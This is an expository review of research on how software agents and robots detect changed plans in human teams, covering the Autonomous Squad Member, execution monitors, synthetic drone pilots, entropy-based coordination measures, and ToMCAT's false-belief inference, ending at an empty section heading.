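Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter pilots could interpret one another's movements because the same people had programmed all of them. A robot that accompanies soldiers lacks this advantage. Soldiers who come under fire run for cover and shout to one another, and are unlikely to stop and enter a new goal into the robot's interface.

In the mid-2010s, the US Army Research Laboratory led a project to design the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), a robot meant to recognize when its squad's plan had changed. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes how the robot would infer the squad's goals from what it saw and overheard, then choose a matching goal of its own.

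### The reasoning loop

The design comes from goal reasoning, which *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) defines as the study of agents that can deliberate on and select their own objectives. An ordinary planning program finds actions that achieve a given goal, but a goal-reasoning agent can also decide that the goal no longer suits the situation. In the first version that Aha's group developed, the planner produces a list of expected states along with the plan. The agent compares these states with what it observes. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, uses it to propose a new goal, and decides which of its pending goals to pursue.

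Aha's group ran this loop on a real underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle was surveying an area when a simulated surface vessel approached. Engine noise alone was unexpected but did not make the vehicle change its goal. If it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile and retreated to a safe point. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

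The underwater vehicle only had to check its own plan, but the ASM also has to work out what its teammates are trying to do, so its loop has extra steps. A language interpreter turns overheard speech into facts, using a small grammar that covers only the mission and likely interruptions. From "Enemy sniper", for example, it records that someone outside the robot's team has a sniper rifle.

A program called DiscoverHistory then looks for a sequence of actions and events that would explain everything the robot has observed. This is the main step where the ASM compares observation with expectation. DiscoverHistory keeps a running explanation, and when a new observation contradicts it, the program looks for a revision that removes the contradiction. For example, it may add an action that the robot did not see, or assume that something had been true from the start.

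The inferred actions go to a plan recogniser called SET-PR, which scores them against every plan in its library and returns the best match and its goal. The last two components are supposed to choose a goal for the robot in light of its teammates' goals and make a plan to achieve it.

### A patrol under fire

Gillespie and colleagues demonstrated the system in a scripted simulation. Three soldiers and the robot are on a reconnaissance mission, moving between checkpoints and splitting up at each one to investigate nearby routes. At the first checkpoint, all three soldiers have the goal of investigating a route, and member 2 is setting off. The robot's account of events already includes a shot from somebody it cannot identify when member 3 shouts "Man down".

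The interpreter records that somebody on the robot's team is injured. DiscoverHistory has nothing in its account that would have caused an injury, so it produces two explanations. Either somebody has just been shot, or somebody was injured all along and member 3 has only now mentioned it. Neither explanation identifies the casualty. DiscoverHistory keeps both and passes the more plausible one to the plan recogniser.

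By this time, members 1 and 3 have already changed their goals, but the plan recogniser does not detect the change until it has more observations. The robot's account then includes member 3 taking up a defensive position by a tree, and the recogniser correctly reports that members 1 and 3 are responding to a sniper and that an enemy is shooting at the team.

The ASM had detected and diagnosed the plan mismatch but could not repair it, because most of the goal selector was still future work and the version in the demonstration always returned the same goal. Gillespie and colleagues planned to begin with rules written by military experts, because a robot that switched to the wrong goal could endanger the mission. They also wanted the selector to account for how goals had changed over time. If a soldier who normally scouts takes on a goal reserved for squad leaders, something has probably happened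 to the leader, and the robot could inform headquarters.

Parts of the design may make a changed plan harder to notice. Vattam, Aha and Floyd, in *Case-Based Plan Recognition Using Action Sequence Graphs*, built SET-PR to tolerate missing and misclassified actions, because a robot with a partial view will make such errors. But the first action of a new plan can look like an error in observing the old one. DiscoverHistory could make this worse. To save time, it uses SET-PR's current prediction of the plan to help infer what the soldiers are doing, and SET-PR then uses those inferred actions as evidence about the plan. An outdated prediction can therefore lead to wrong inferences about the soldiers' actions, which then support the outdated prediction. The demonstration was a single scripted case, so it does not show how often this would happen.

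### Tests of whether the robot understood the squad

Gillespie and colleagues reported no measurements. In *Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain*, Molineaux and Aha (2015) measured DiscoverHistory's performance in the same simulated setting. The robot's three teammates were programs that often replanned and chose their actions partly at random, so each run was different.

The researchers compared DiscoverHistory with a simpler method that considered every action the teammates could have taken after each observation. The number of possible explanations soon became too large to store, so the simpler method kept a random selection of up to 10 or 30 that still fitted the evidence. Each version completed ten runs. Because the teammates were programs, the researchers knew what had happened and could check every inferred action and event.

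The researchers measured precision, the share of inferred actions and events that were real, and recall, the share of real ones that the robot inferred. An inference with some details missing earned partial credit. DiscoverHistory scored about as well as the 30-explanation baseline for much of the run and significantly better than both baselines by the end. No method's recall rose far above 0.8, because some events happened where the robot could not observe their effects. DiscoverHistory and the baselines differed much more in speed than in precision or recall.

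| Method | Average time per observation | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoverHistory | 2.2 seconds | 5.4 minutes |
| Baseline, 10 explanations | 45.2 seconds | 94.0 minutes |
| Baseline, 30 explanations | 176.1 seconds | 425.6 minutes |

New information reached the robot every 45.5 seconds on average. The 10-explanation baseline would have used almost all of that time, while DiscoverHistory left about 43 seconds for replanning. At that rate, the ASM could take most of a minute to notice a change of plan if it needs one more informative observation after the shout, although observations would probably arrive faster in a firefight.

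Molineaux and Aha scored actions and events, but not goals. A robot could correctly infer that a soldier had moved behind a tree and still be wrong about why. Human teammates would also be harder to read than programs, because a robot cannot count on having internal knowledge of them. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* criticises earlier research for rarely examining how much recognition systems gain from such knowledge of the agents they observe.

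Soldiers contributed to the project as interviewees. Swiecicki, Elliott and Wooldridge (2015) asked 18 of them what information they would need at each point in a scenario and what a robot should do to help. The answers were meant to shape the simulations. There appears to be no published test of the complete ASM loop with soldiers or simulated teammates.

### Tests of whether people understood the robot

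Other experiments in the project examined the reverse problem, whether a person could follow what the robot was doing. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 college students play a soldier monitoring the ASM on a display. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw information about its reasoning, and a third saw all of this plus projections of what would happen next. The groups did not score significantly differently on questions about what the robot was doing and why. Trust in the robot rose over the session only in the second group.

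*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports more encouraging results from a later experiment, in which 60 people monitored the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Participants understood the robot's situation better and trusted the robot more when the display gave them more information. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) then varied both the robot's reliability and the amount of information.

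A clear display could help soldiers notice that the robot has an outdated goal and correct it. But these studies measured what the person at the display understood, so high scores would not show that the robot could understand a squad. In Boyce and colleagues' experiment, the ASM was an icon moving along a predefined path and had no human plan to infer.

### Matching movements to an expected course of action

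An agent that has the team's written plan has an easier task, because it only needs to check whether the team is still following it. In *Agent Support for Human Team Collaboration in Uncertain Environments*, Masato, Norman and Vasconcelos proposed such a monitor for several human teams working on one military or emergency operation. Each team has its own software agent, which has the expected course of action, including what each team should do, where, and usually by when.

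The agent samples the team members' positions at regular intervals. It does not use speech because the researchers thought that noise and overlapping voices would make it too hard to transcribe. A classifier looks for the formations and movement patterns that trained teams use, and the agent matches these to steps in the plan. The agent also monitors checkpoints, conditions that call for a decision by the team leader. Each has a deadline, after which the information would come too late to be useful.

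Two teams may swap jobs because of the terrain. The operation can still succeed, but only if both teams know about the swap, and a hill or a radio fault may keep them from finding out. When an agent sees its team carrying out the other team's step, it first tries to fit this into the overall plan, perhaps by exchanging status updates with the other team's agent. If that fails, it warns the team leader that the group is uncoordinated and needs to make a decision. The people may be wrong as well as the agent, since either team may have an outdated idea of what the other is doing.

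The agent also needs to notice when its team is doing something that is not in the plan at all. The hospital robot, whose beliefs in the known plans always added up to one, could not do this. Masato and colleagues use Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows an agent to assign belief to a whole set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Let Θ be the set of all steps in the plan and k the accuracy of the classifier. When the classifier recognises step B, the agent assigns

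m(B) = k and m(Θ) = 1 − k.

The second term is the belief that the team is on some unspecified step of the plan. When the classifier recognises nothing, the agent assigns k to the empty set, meaning none of the steps, and 1 − k to Θ. Its total belief that the team is following the plan then falls below 1, a sign of trouble.

Whether this works depends on how the agent combines new evidence with old. Suppose k is 0.9 and the agent has just recognised the first step, so it assigns 0.9 to that step and 0.1 to Θ. After one more observation, the agent has a new total belief that the team is doing something in the plan, and the table shows this total under three rules for combining the evidence.

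| Combination rule | The team moves on to the second step | The agent recognises nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 100% | 100% |
| Smets' | 19% | 10% |
| Combination by compromise | 100% | 51% |

Dempster's rule discards any conflict and rescales what is left, so the agent never suspects a change of plan. Smets' rule assigns all conflict to the empty set, so the agent raises a false alarm when the team moves on to its next step. Masato and colleagues chose the compromise rule, which divides conflicting belief between the old evidence and the new. If the team moves on, the agent assigns about 49 per cent of its belief to each of the two steps and the small remainder to larger sets of steps that include at least one of them. If the agent recognises nothing, nearly half of its belief goes to the empty set.

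The paper describes research in progress and reports no results. Masato and colleagues planned to test the agents with people playing *Battlefield 2*, a video game in which two teams of soldiers fight each other. They expected this to be more realistic than clicking on a map, but warned that players may become bored or reckless because nothing real is at stake. They also had to adapt the movement classifier to work while a team was still moving, because its developers had tested it only on complete recordings.

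### Alerting a commander without too many alarms

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes software "execution assistants" that monitor incoming reports for a human controller. One covers Army small-unit operations involving hundreds of soldiers, robots and vehicles. It alerts the controller when an event threatens the plan or someone's safety, and the controller decides what to do.

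OVERSEER had to infer what each agent in a distant team was doing from the team's messages, whereas the Army assistant can compare reports of the team's positions, for example from GPS devices, directly with the plan. It might alert the controller that a unit is late or out of position, that somebody has withdrawn from a task, or that enemies have appeared in unexpected places. It can also warn of problems in advance, such as when a robot is falling so far behind that it will miss a deadline.

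Alerting on every such event would overwhelm the controller. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 per cent of alarms were false, and they argue that a similar rate would make an assistant useless in fast-moving operations. They therefore estimate the value of an alert separately from the value of the information in it. Information is valuable if it could affect a decision and the controller doesn't already know it. The value of an alert also depends on what it interrupts. Important news may have to wait while the controller deals with something more urgent, whereas an old fact may deserve an alert if the controller is about to make a decision that depends on it and seems to have forgotten it.

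Nobody could list every option and outcome in a military operation, so the assistant estimates these values with rules of thumb that the researchers developed with feedback from domain experts. The rules account for the plan, the age and source of a report, and how much the situation has changed since the controller's last update. If a unit slowly drifts off course, each new position may differ only slightly from the one before. The assistant compares each position with what the controller last knew, so it can raise one alert when the total change becomes important. It sorts alerts into four priority levels, and the controller can adjust the thresholds or have them change with the mission.

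Domain experts judged fewer than 10 per cent of the assistants' alerts to be unwanted. That is a share of the alerts issued, so it does not count events the assistants failed to report. For example, if a controller should know about 200 events and an assistant reports 95 of them plus five unwanted alerts, its unwanted rate is 5 per cent, but it has missed 105 events.

Nor is every unwanted alert a false alarm, because an accurate alert may still be unwanted if the controller already knows about the problem.

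The figure does not measure whether the assistant detects changed plans either. If a squad adopts a new plan and the assistant still has the old one, the assistant will report that the squad is out of position. That is useful because the controller can call the squad and ask, but the assistant has not recognised the new plan.

### Exercises with soldiers and physical robots

Experienced fighter pilots have each led a team of one to three simulated drones controlled by another of Aha's goal-reasoning agents. They reported that the agent reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. The agent could change its goal when the pilot gave a command or when its own plan ran into problems. The pilots' ratings therefore do not show whether the agent would have noticed an unannounced change in the pilot's plan.

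Marines have tested autonomous systems outdoors in Squad X, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Stone reports in *Knock, knock. Who's there?* that a week of trials at Twentynine Palms, California, showed the importance of including artificial intelligence in mission planning and rehearsal. A robot included in the planning would start with the right plan but would still need a way to detect later changes.

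The U.S. Army's *US Military Academy cadets collaborate with lab to enhance Soldier-robot teaming* describes field experiments with flying and wheeled robots. The researchers want squads to assign tasks to robots the same way they assign them to soldiers. This would make it easier to tell a robot about a new plan, but somebody would still have to remember to do so. Researchers could also measure whether a robot can notice the change for itself during exercises with rescuers, such as those of the European disaster-response project TRADR.

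## Drone crews with a software pilot

Nobody appears to have tested the Autonomous Squad Member in a squad of people, but another program has worked as a full member of a human crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments in which the program piloted a simulated reconnaissance drone alongside two people. The researchers measured how well the crews flew and how they coordinated, including when unexpected events upset the plan.

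The pilot controls the drone's heading, altitude and speed. A navigator plans the route and passes on the speed and altitude limits for each point along it, and a photographer sets the camera and takes pictures of the targets. They communicate only by typed messages. The navigator should first send the pilot the information about each target. The pilot and photographer then negotiate an altitude and speed that suit the camera, and finally the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good. With 11 or 12 targets in a 40-minute mission, the crew has to settle the next part of its shared plan about every three and a half minutes.

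The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot on ACT-R, a computer model of human thought processes such as memory and learning. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still could not interpret ambiguous messages, and some of them made it malfunction, so the researchers gave its teammates message templates.

### Software, novice and expert pilots

Cooke and colleagues compared 30 crews that each flew five missions. Ten crews had the software pilot, ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who played an expert pilot, following a script for when to ask teammates for information and when to supply it. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) also reported on the three kinds of crew in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*.

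A crew began each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets, slow photography and time spent in a warning or alarm state. The pilot had a separate score for flying. Target efficiency depended on how long the drone spent at each target before the crew got a good picture.

| Average score | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew performance | 293 | 249 | 398 |
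| Pilot's own performance | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the software pilot did about as well overall as crews with novice pilots (the difference was not significant), but they were significantly slower at the targets, where the three members had to work together most closely. Crews with the expert pilot did best on every measure, although their navigators and photographers were ordinary participants.

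The software pilot had scored 889 across 120 test runs with simple software partners, but it averaged 608 with people. Its score also fell over the first four missions, while the novices' scores rose. Some of this may be due to faults in the program. In four missions it did not interact with its teammates at all, even when their messages were clear and timely, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. Its results also varied about three times as much as the novices'. Still, a designer who had tested this pilot only with other programs would have overestimated how well it would do in a human crew.

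### Staging a surprise

To see how the crews handled a change of plan, the experimenters introduced events they called roadblocks, such as a new target appearing partway through a mission. The navigator then has to fit the target into the route and give the pilot its limits, the pilot has to agree an altitude and speed with the photographer, and the photographer has to take the picture. If any of them keeps working from the old list of targets, the crew has a plan mismatch.

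Researchers often measure awareness by asking each person what they know. Cooke and colleagues instead define a team's situation awareness as timely perception of a change, followed by corrective action from only the members needed. Under this definition, a navigator who spots the new target and tells nobody does not add to the crew's awareness.

The experimenters scored communication and outcome separately. After each photographed target, two of them independently rated whether the right information had reached the right person in the right order, whether it had arrived in time, and whether the messages were clear. Their agreement was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The crew scored 1 for each roadblock it overcame and 0 for each it did not. A zero could mean that nobody noticed the problem, that somebody noticed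 but did not pass it on, or that everybody knew but acted too late, and an agent would need a different fix for each.

The expert's crews had about four times the novice crews' odds of overcoming a roadblock, and about seven times the odds of the software pilot's crews. The software pilot's crews overcame fewer roadblocks than the novice crews, but that difference was not statistically significant. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of later research, describes crews with software members as significantly less aware of unexpected events and as structurally rigid in a way that human crews are not. The comparison with novices does not support so strong a conclusion, and an expert is a demanding standard for any newcomer.

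Crews also faced different numbers of roadblocks, because each roadblock began only when the drone reached a certain place. The expert's crews triggered more than the others did.

One kind of roadblock, cutting the message link between two crew members, had already failed in an earlier experiment with all-human crews. The experimenters expected the crews to notice and find another route for the information, but the crews mostly did not notice. In another experiment, an average of 10.5 seconds passed between sending a typed message and reading it, so a short silence was normal. Much like Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter pilots, the human crews took silence to mean that all was well.

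### Pushing and pulling information

A crew member can push information by sending it before anyone asks, or pull it by asking a teammate for it. For example, a navigator pushes by writing "next target needs 2,000 feet", and a pilot pulls by writing "what altitude for the next target?" Pulling takes an extra message and depends on the pilot realising that something is missing.

A pilot who is missing an altitude knows to ask for one. But if the crew drops a target after the pilot has received its altitude, the pilot has no reason to ask anything, so somebody has to tell the pilot about the change without being asked.

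Observers counted how often crew members reported their own status and how often they asked about a teammate's. The expert's crews averaged 25.5 updates about their own status, the novices' crews 19.3 and the software pilot's crews 14.9. Between the first and last missions, questions about a teammate's status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in the novices' crews and from 17.9 to 12.7 in the expert's, but hardly changed in the software pilot's, from 5.5 to 5.8. Repeated requests were most common in the software pilot's crews.

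Cooke and colleagues conclude that the software pilot's crews relied more on pulling information than pushing it and did not mature as the others did. However, these crews asked fewer questions about a teammate's status than either kind of human crew, even at the end, which makes the counts harder to interpret. The human crews asked many questions at first and fewer as members learned what the others would want, and the software pilot's crews seem to have lacked that learning.

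Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, trace the problem to the pilot's design. It could communicate and had information about its own needs, but it had very little representation of its teammates' tasks and could not anticipate what they would need. Over time its passive habits spread to the people, an effect they call entrainment. Entrainment could also help a crew. The expert's well-timed questions drew information out of the navigator and photographer, and only the expert's crews clearly improved over the missions.

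Some of the effect may come from what people expect of a machine. In an earlier experiment, all 20 crews had a human pilot, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in ten of them that the pilot was a computer. Those crews planned less and were slower at the targets, but they made more suggestions to their teammates and liked the pilot more. Ninety per cent of the people in these crews said afterwards that they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question itself may have prompted that answer. Still, crews' beliefs about the pilot changed how they coordinated, so better software might not remove the whole difference.

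### When the pilot itself goes wrong

The later experiments reversed the problem. The pilot sometimes departed from the crew's working plan, so the navigator and photographer were the ones who could have the wrong model of a teammate. They thought the pilot was a program, but it was a trained experimenter in another room, imitating the software's limited vocabulary. Researchers used this setup, called a Wizard of Oz experiment, so that the failures would be the same for every crew.

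Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) describe the failures in detail in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*. In their first experiment, 22 crews each flew ten missions over two sessions. The first mission went normally. Every later one included an automation failure, in which equipment broke, and an autonomy failure, in which the software pilot behaved wrongly. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the experimenters simulated a cyberattack that hijacked the pilot.

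| Failure | What happened | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The photographer's or pilot's screen lost flight information | Get the information from a teammate |
| Autonomy: comprehension | The pilot kept asking for information it had already received | Notice the error and send the correct information again |
| Autonomy: anticipation | The pilot left for the next target before the photographer was ready | Notice and order the pilot back |
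| Autonomy: misunderstanding | The pilot used the wrong altitude or speed | Repeat the right settings until the pilot adopted them |
| Cyberattack | The pilot flew towards an enemy site and gave false information | Warn "Intelligence", a role played by an experimenter |

A blank screen is obvious to the person sitting at it. The autonomy failures were harder to discover because the crew had to work out from the pilot's messages and flying that it had misinterpreted the plan. If the drone turns away early, the photographer has to work out that the pilot is treating the picture as finished. The cyberattack was the hardest to discover because the pilot's messages contradicted what the drone was doing.

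As the missions went on, crews overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, and they did poorly against the cyberattack. The decline may reflect the kind of failure they faced rather than a loss of watchfulness, since the last three missions all used the misunderstanding failure, whereas earlier ones had mixed the three kinds.

Demir and colleagues compare two crews in the final mission. In one, all three members sent more messages during every failure, and the crew overcame them all, including the attack. The other crew handled the broken display the same way, but its navigator sent no messages during the autonomy failure, and its photographer did not respond effectively to the attack.

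Thirty further crews each received one of three kinds of training. One group practised with a pilot that coached them to send and request information on time, a second was taught that the pilot was imperfect and that they should be persistent with it, and a third had only the standard training. The researchers expected the coaching to help mainly with broken displays, but *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues) reports that coached crews were more likely to overcome failures in the pilot's own reasoning. Warning crews about the pilot's limits seemed to give them more accurate expectations while maintaining their trust, according to *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021).

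### Measuring coordination from signals

Human observers rated these crews target by target, which is slow and not very consistent (kappa = 0.36). The researchers also developed measures that a computer could calculate during the flight.

The simplest uses the three steps for each target. If I is the time when the navigator sends the information, N the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and F the time when the photographer gives feedback, the coordination score is

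κ = (F − I) ÷ (F − N).

Suppose the navigator sends the information at minute 0, the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute 2, and the photographer reports a good picture at minute 4. The score is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. If the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute 0 and the information arrives only at minute 2, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A score below 1 therefore shows that the steps happened in the wrong order. But each target gets only one score, and a person or program has to read the messages to find the three steps.

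Another measure, determinism, uses only the times of the messages. Demir and colleagues recorded whether each crew member sent a message in each minute of a mission, then looked for stretches in which the crew's pattern of activity repeated an earlier stretch. Determinism is the share of repetitions that belong to these longer sequences, ranging from 0 per cent if the pattern never repeats to 100 per cent if it repeats perfectly.

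In three example crews, determinism was 34 per cent with a novice pilot, 47 per cent with the expert and 52 per cent with the software. Demir and colleagues describe novice crews as unstable, software-piloted crews as rigid and the expert's crews as metastable, a flexible middle state that they argue helps a crew adapt. However, any such benefit is hard to separate from the expert's skill. A high determinism score also does not always mean disciplined teamwork, since much of the repetition in the software pilot's crew came from periods when all three members were silent.

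Grimm and colleagues used a broader set of signals. Every second, they recorded which message channels were active, what the drone was doing and which controls the crew was using, 39 signals in all. Each combination of values counted as one state of the whole system. They then calculated the entropy, or variety, of the states in the last 120 seconds:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the share of the window spent in each state and the sum runs over all the states. If the system stays in one state for the full two minutes, H is 0. Two states with equal shares give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. A rise in entropy suggests that the crew has left its routine and is trying out other ways of working.

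Entropy was higher during automation failures than in routine flight, and higher still during autonomy failures. The increase was much the same in crews that performed badly as in crews that performed well, so its size indicates that something is wrong but not whether the crew is coping. Part of the increase may also come directly from the failure, because a software pilot that keeps sending the same question adds messages even if nobody else changes what they are doing.

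The speed of the response was somewhat more informative. Grimm and colleagues timed how long entropy took to become unusually high, to peak and to return to normal. In the first experiment, crews whose drone signals went through these stages sooner during autonomy failures were more efficient at the target. The correlations were about −0.32 to −0.33, so differences in timing accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The researchers tested 192 correlations and found 32 that were significant, compared with about ten expected by chance alone. In several of the 32, however, slower crews did better.

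In the second experiment, faster responses were associated with success against the cyberattack. Response times had no significant correlation with how well the crews did during another failure, in which the experimenters cut the link from the photographer to the pilot without the pilot's knowledge. The photographer then had to send messages through the navigator. Of the failures, this one is most like an agent missing a change of plan.

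The researchers also measured these timings from a moment they already knew, because they had caused the failure. They set the threshold for "unusually high" from the data within each failure, which ensured that every failure had a beginning, a peak and an end. A working alarm would have to set its threshold from earlier flight, without knowing whether a failure was coming. Its designers would need to measure how often it raised false alarms and how late it detected real failures.

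### A proposal to manage coordination automatically

The NATO paper *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, by Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe, proposes building such an alarm and connecting it to advice. The system would monitor messages, vehicle positions and people's physiological signals across a large operation. When it found an abnormal pattern, it would locate the source, compare the pattern with known problems and give the user a list of likely causes and remedies. If an enemy jammed the link between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, for example, it might recommend another network with enough capacity to continue the mission. For problems it had never encountered, it would use a language model to discuss the situation with the user.

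The researchers' demonstration was much narrower. Eight people acted out a space mission from a script, playing astronauts, ground controllers and the operators of orbiters and a Mars rover. The script included disruptions, such as an asteroid strike on the Moon and an astronaut whose tether came loose. It had the participants respond to the disruptions promptly in one run and delay or temporarily ignore them in another. Entropy rose after the disruptions and then recovered in both runs, and this cycle was faster when the participants responded promptly.

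The researchers also calculated how much each message channel influenced the whole system, using mutual information, which measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another. *Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies* describes the work as two engineering tests and reports that this measure was more sensitive than counting messages.

So the signals can distinguish a prompt response from a slow one when the script makes them different. The NATO paper gives no results for automatic diagnosis or recommended remedies. None of the participants had to discover that the plan had changed, because they all had the script. Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe acknowledge that scripted exercises produce too little data for ordinary machine learning and that serious disruptions are rare in real operations too. They have also found that turning the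 measurements into useful advice takes different work for each application.

### Changed coordination and changed plans

A spike in entropy shows that something has changed, but not necessarily the plan. When the photographer's screen fails, the crew still wants the same picture of the same target, but its messages change because somebody has to supply the missing information. A new target or a hijacked pilot can produce a similar burst of messages. An agent in the crew should read out the missing numbers if the screen has failed, adopt the new target if there is one, and warn somebody if the pilot has been hijacked.

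The plan can also change while entropy stays normal. Suppose a crew's first plan alternates every few seconds between two system states, A and B, and the crew then switches permanently to a plan that alternates between C and D. With Grimm and colleagues' two-minute window, the entropy would be as follows.

| Time since the switch | Seconds in A, B, C and D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 60, 60, 0, 0 | 1 bit |
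| 1 minute | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 2 bits |
| 2 minutes | 0, 0, 60, 60 | 1 bit |

The signal rises while the window contains both plans, then returns to its old value. An agent that takes this return to mean the trouble is over will carry on with the first plan. If the second plan uses the same states in the same proportions, perhaps because the crew is flying to a different target in its usual way, the signal may not rise at all. The calculation uses how often each state occurs but ignores which state it is.

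An agent could still use entropy, which takes little computation, as a reason to look more closely or ask a teammate what has happened. To identify the new plan, it would need the content that entropy leaves out, such as the next target's name or the drone's destination. The crews needed the same information during the cyberattack, when the navigator or photographer had to recognise that the next point on the route belonged to the enemy.

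## Detecting that teammates hold different beliefs: a rescue game and a simulated hospital

Entropy can show that a crew's routine has broken down, but not what anyone in the crew believes. Other researchers have built programs that try to infer beliefs directly. One way to test such a program is to plant a false belief in one team member and see whether the program can identify that person. ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, ran this kind of test with 64 teams of people playing a rescue game.

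*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which three players, each at their own computer, had 15 minutes to search a damaged office building in the video game Minecraft. A player with a medical kit could treat a regular victim alone, for 10 points. A critical victim was worth 50 points but could be treated only after all three players had gathered there. Instead of a medical kit, players could carry a hammer to clear rubble or a stretcher to move victims. They talked over a voice channel and could leave numbered blocks by the doors as signs to one another. Huang, Freeman and colleagues (2022) published the data in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 2*.

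Each player's screen showed a key to the blocks. Two players had key A, and the third had key B, which swapped the meanings of blocks 1 and 2. The researchers did not tell the players that their keys might differ.

| Block | Key A (two players) | Key B (one player) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim here | Regular victim here |
| 2 | Regular victim here | No victim here |
| 3 | Critical victim here | Critical victim here |

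Suppose Red, who has key A and a hammer, finds a regular victim and puts block 2 by the door. Green, who has the medical kit and key B, takes block 2 to mean an empty room and walks past. The victim may lie there until the mission ends. If Red instead puts block 1 outside an empty room, Green goes in and wastes a few seconds.

Red and Green share a plan that includes marking rooms, but they interpret the marks differently. Each assumes that their own key to the marks is part of the team's common ground. Either key would work if everyone on the team used it.

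### Inferring who has the other key

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, built a program called ToMCAT to work out which player had key B. ToMCAT only observed the game, and the three human players held the models that could be wrong. The algorithm can run during a mission, but the researchers tested it on recordings.

ToMCAT estimates several things that it cannot observe.

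| Hidden variable | Possible values | Can it change during a mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's original key | A or B | No |
| The key the team has adopted | A or B | No |
| Whether each player has noticed a victim | Yes or no | Yes, every second |
| Which player received key B | Player 1, 2 or 3 | No |

The team's key needs its own variable because players can agree to use a different key from the one on their screens. For example, a player who sees key B may put block 2 beside a victim because the team has agreed to use key A.

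ToMCAT uses the players' fields of view and the blocks they put down as evidence. It ignores block 3, which means the same in both keys, and does not use speech. To interpret a block, it must determine whether the player was marking a victim or an empty room. It assumes that players notice every victim on their screens and that this awareness lasts about five seconds on average, with an 80 per cent chance of continuing from each second to the next. If a player waits much longer before putting down a block, ToMCAT will probably treat the block as a sign that no victim is nearby. Changing the average to anything from three to ten seconds made little difference.

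The chance that a player chooses block 1 or block 2 depends on the player's own key, the team's key and whether the player has noticed a victim. ToMCAT learned a probability for each of the eight combinations from training missions.

ToMCAT updates its estimates with a particle filter. It keeps 5,000 particles, each a possible history of when each player was aware of a victim. As new evidence arrives, it extends each history, gives more weight to those that fit the evidence, and replaces unlikely histories with copies of likely ones. It can calculate the probabilities of the keys directly within each history, so it doesn't need particles for them.

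### Following one block through the model

Suppose player 1 has just noticed a regular victim. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, not the ones ToMCAT learned.

| Player 1's own key | Team's key | Chance that player 1 chooses block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.9 |
| A | B | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.6 |
| B | B | 0.1 |

Each row starts with a probability of 0.25. Player 1 then puts down block 2. Multiplying each row's probability by the chance of that move under that row, then dividing by the total, gives 0.45, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The first two rows add up to a 65 per cent chance that player 1's own key is A, and the first and third add up to a 75 per cent chance that the team is using key A. The block is evidence for both, but one block is not enough for ToMCAT to determine which of them explains it.

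Player 3 then notices a different victim and puts down block 1, as key B prescribes. The chance of block 1 in each row is one minus the chance of block 2.

| Estimate | At the start | After player 1's block | After player 3's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's own key is B | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Player 3's own key is B | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| The team has adopted key A | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Player 1 is the one who received key B | 33% | 28% | 24% |
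| Player 2 is the one who received key B | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Player 3 is the one who received key B | 33% | 36% | 44% |

The last three rows use the fact that exactly one player received key B. When a combination contradicts this fact, for example because two players have key B, ToMCAT shares its probability equally among the three players instead of discarding it. Discarding such combinations would raise the final estimate for player 3 from 44 to 62 per cent.

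Something similar happened in one recorded mission. Shortly after the third minute, player 1 put block 2 near some victims, in line with key A. With little other evidence about this player, ToMCAT raised its estimate of the probability that the team was using key A but moved its estimate of player 1's own key in the wrong direction. It corrected this as player 1 put down more blocks, and it quickly identified player 3 as the player with key B.

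### How accurate was it?

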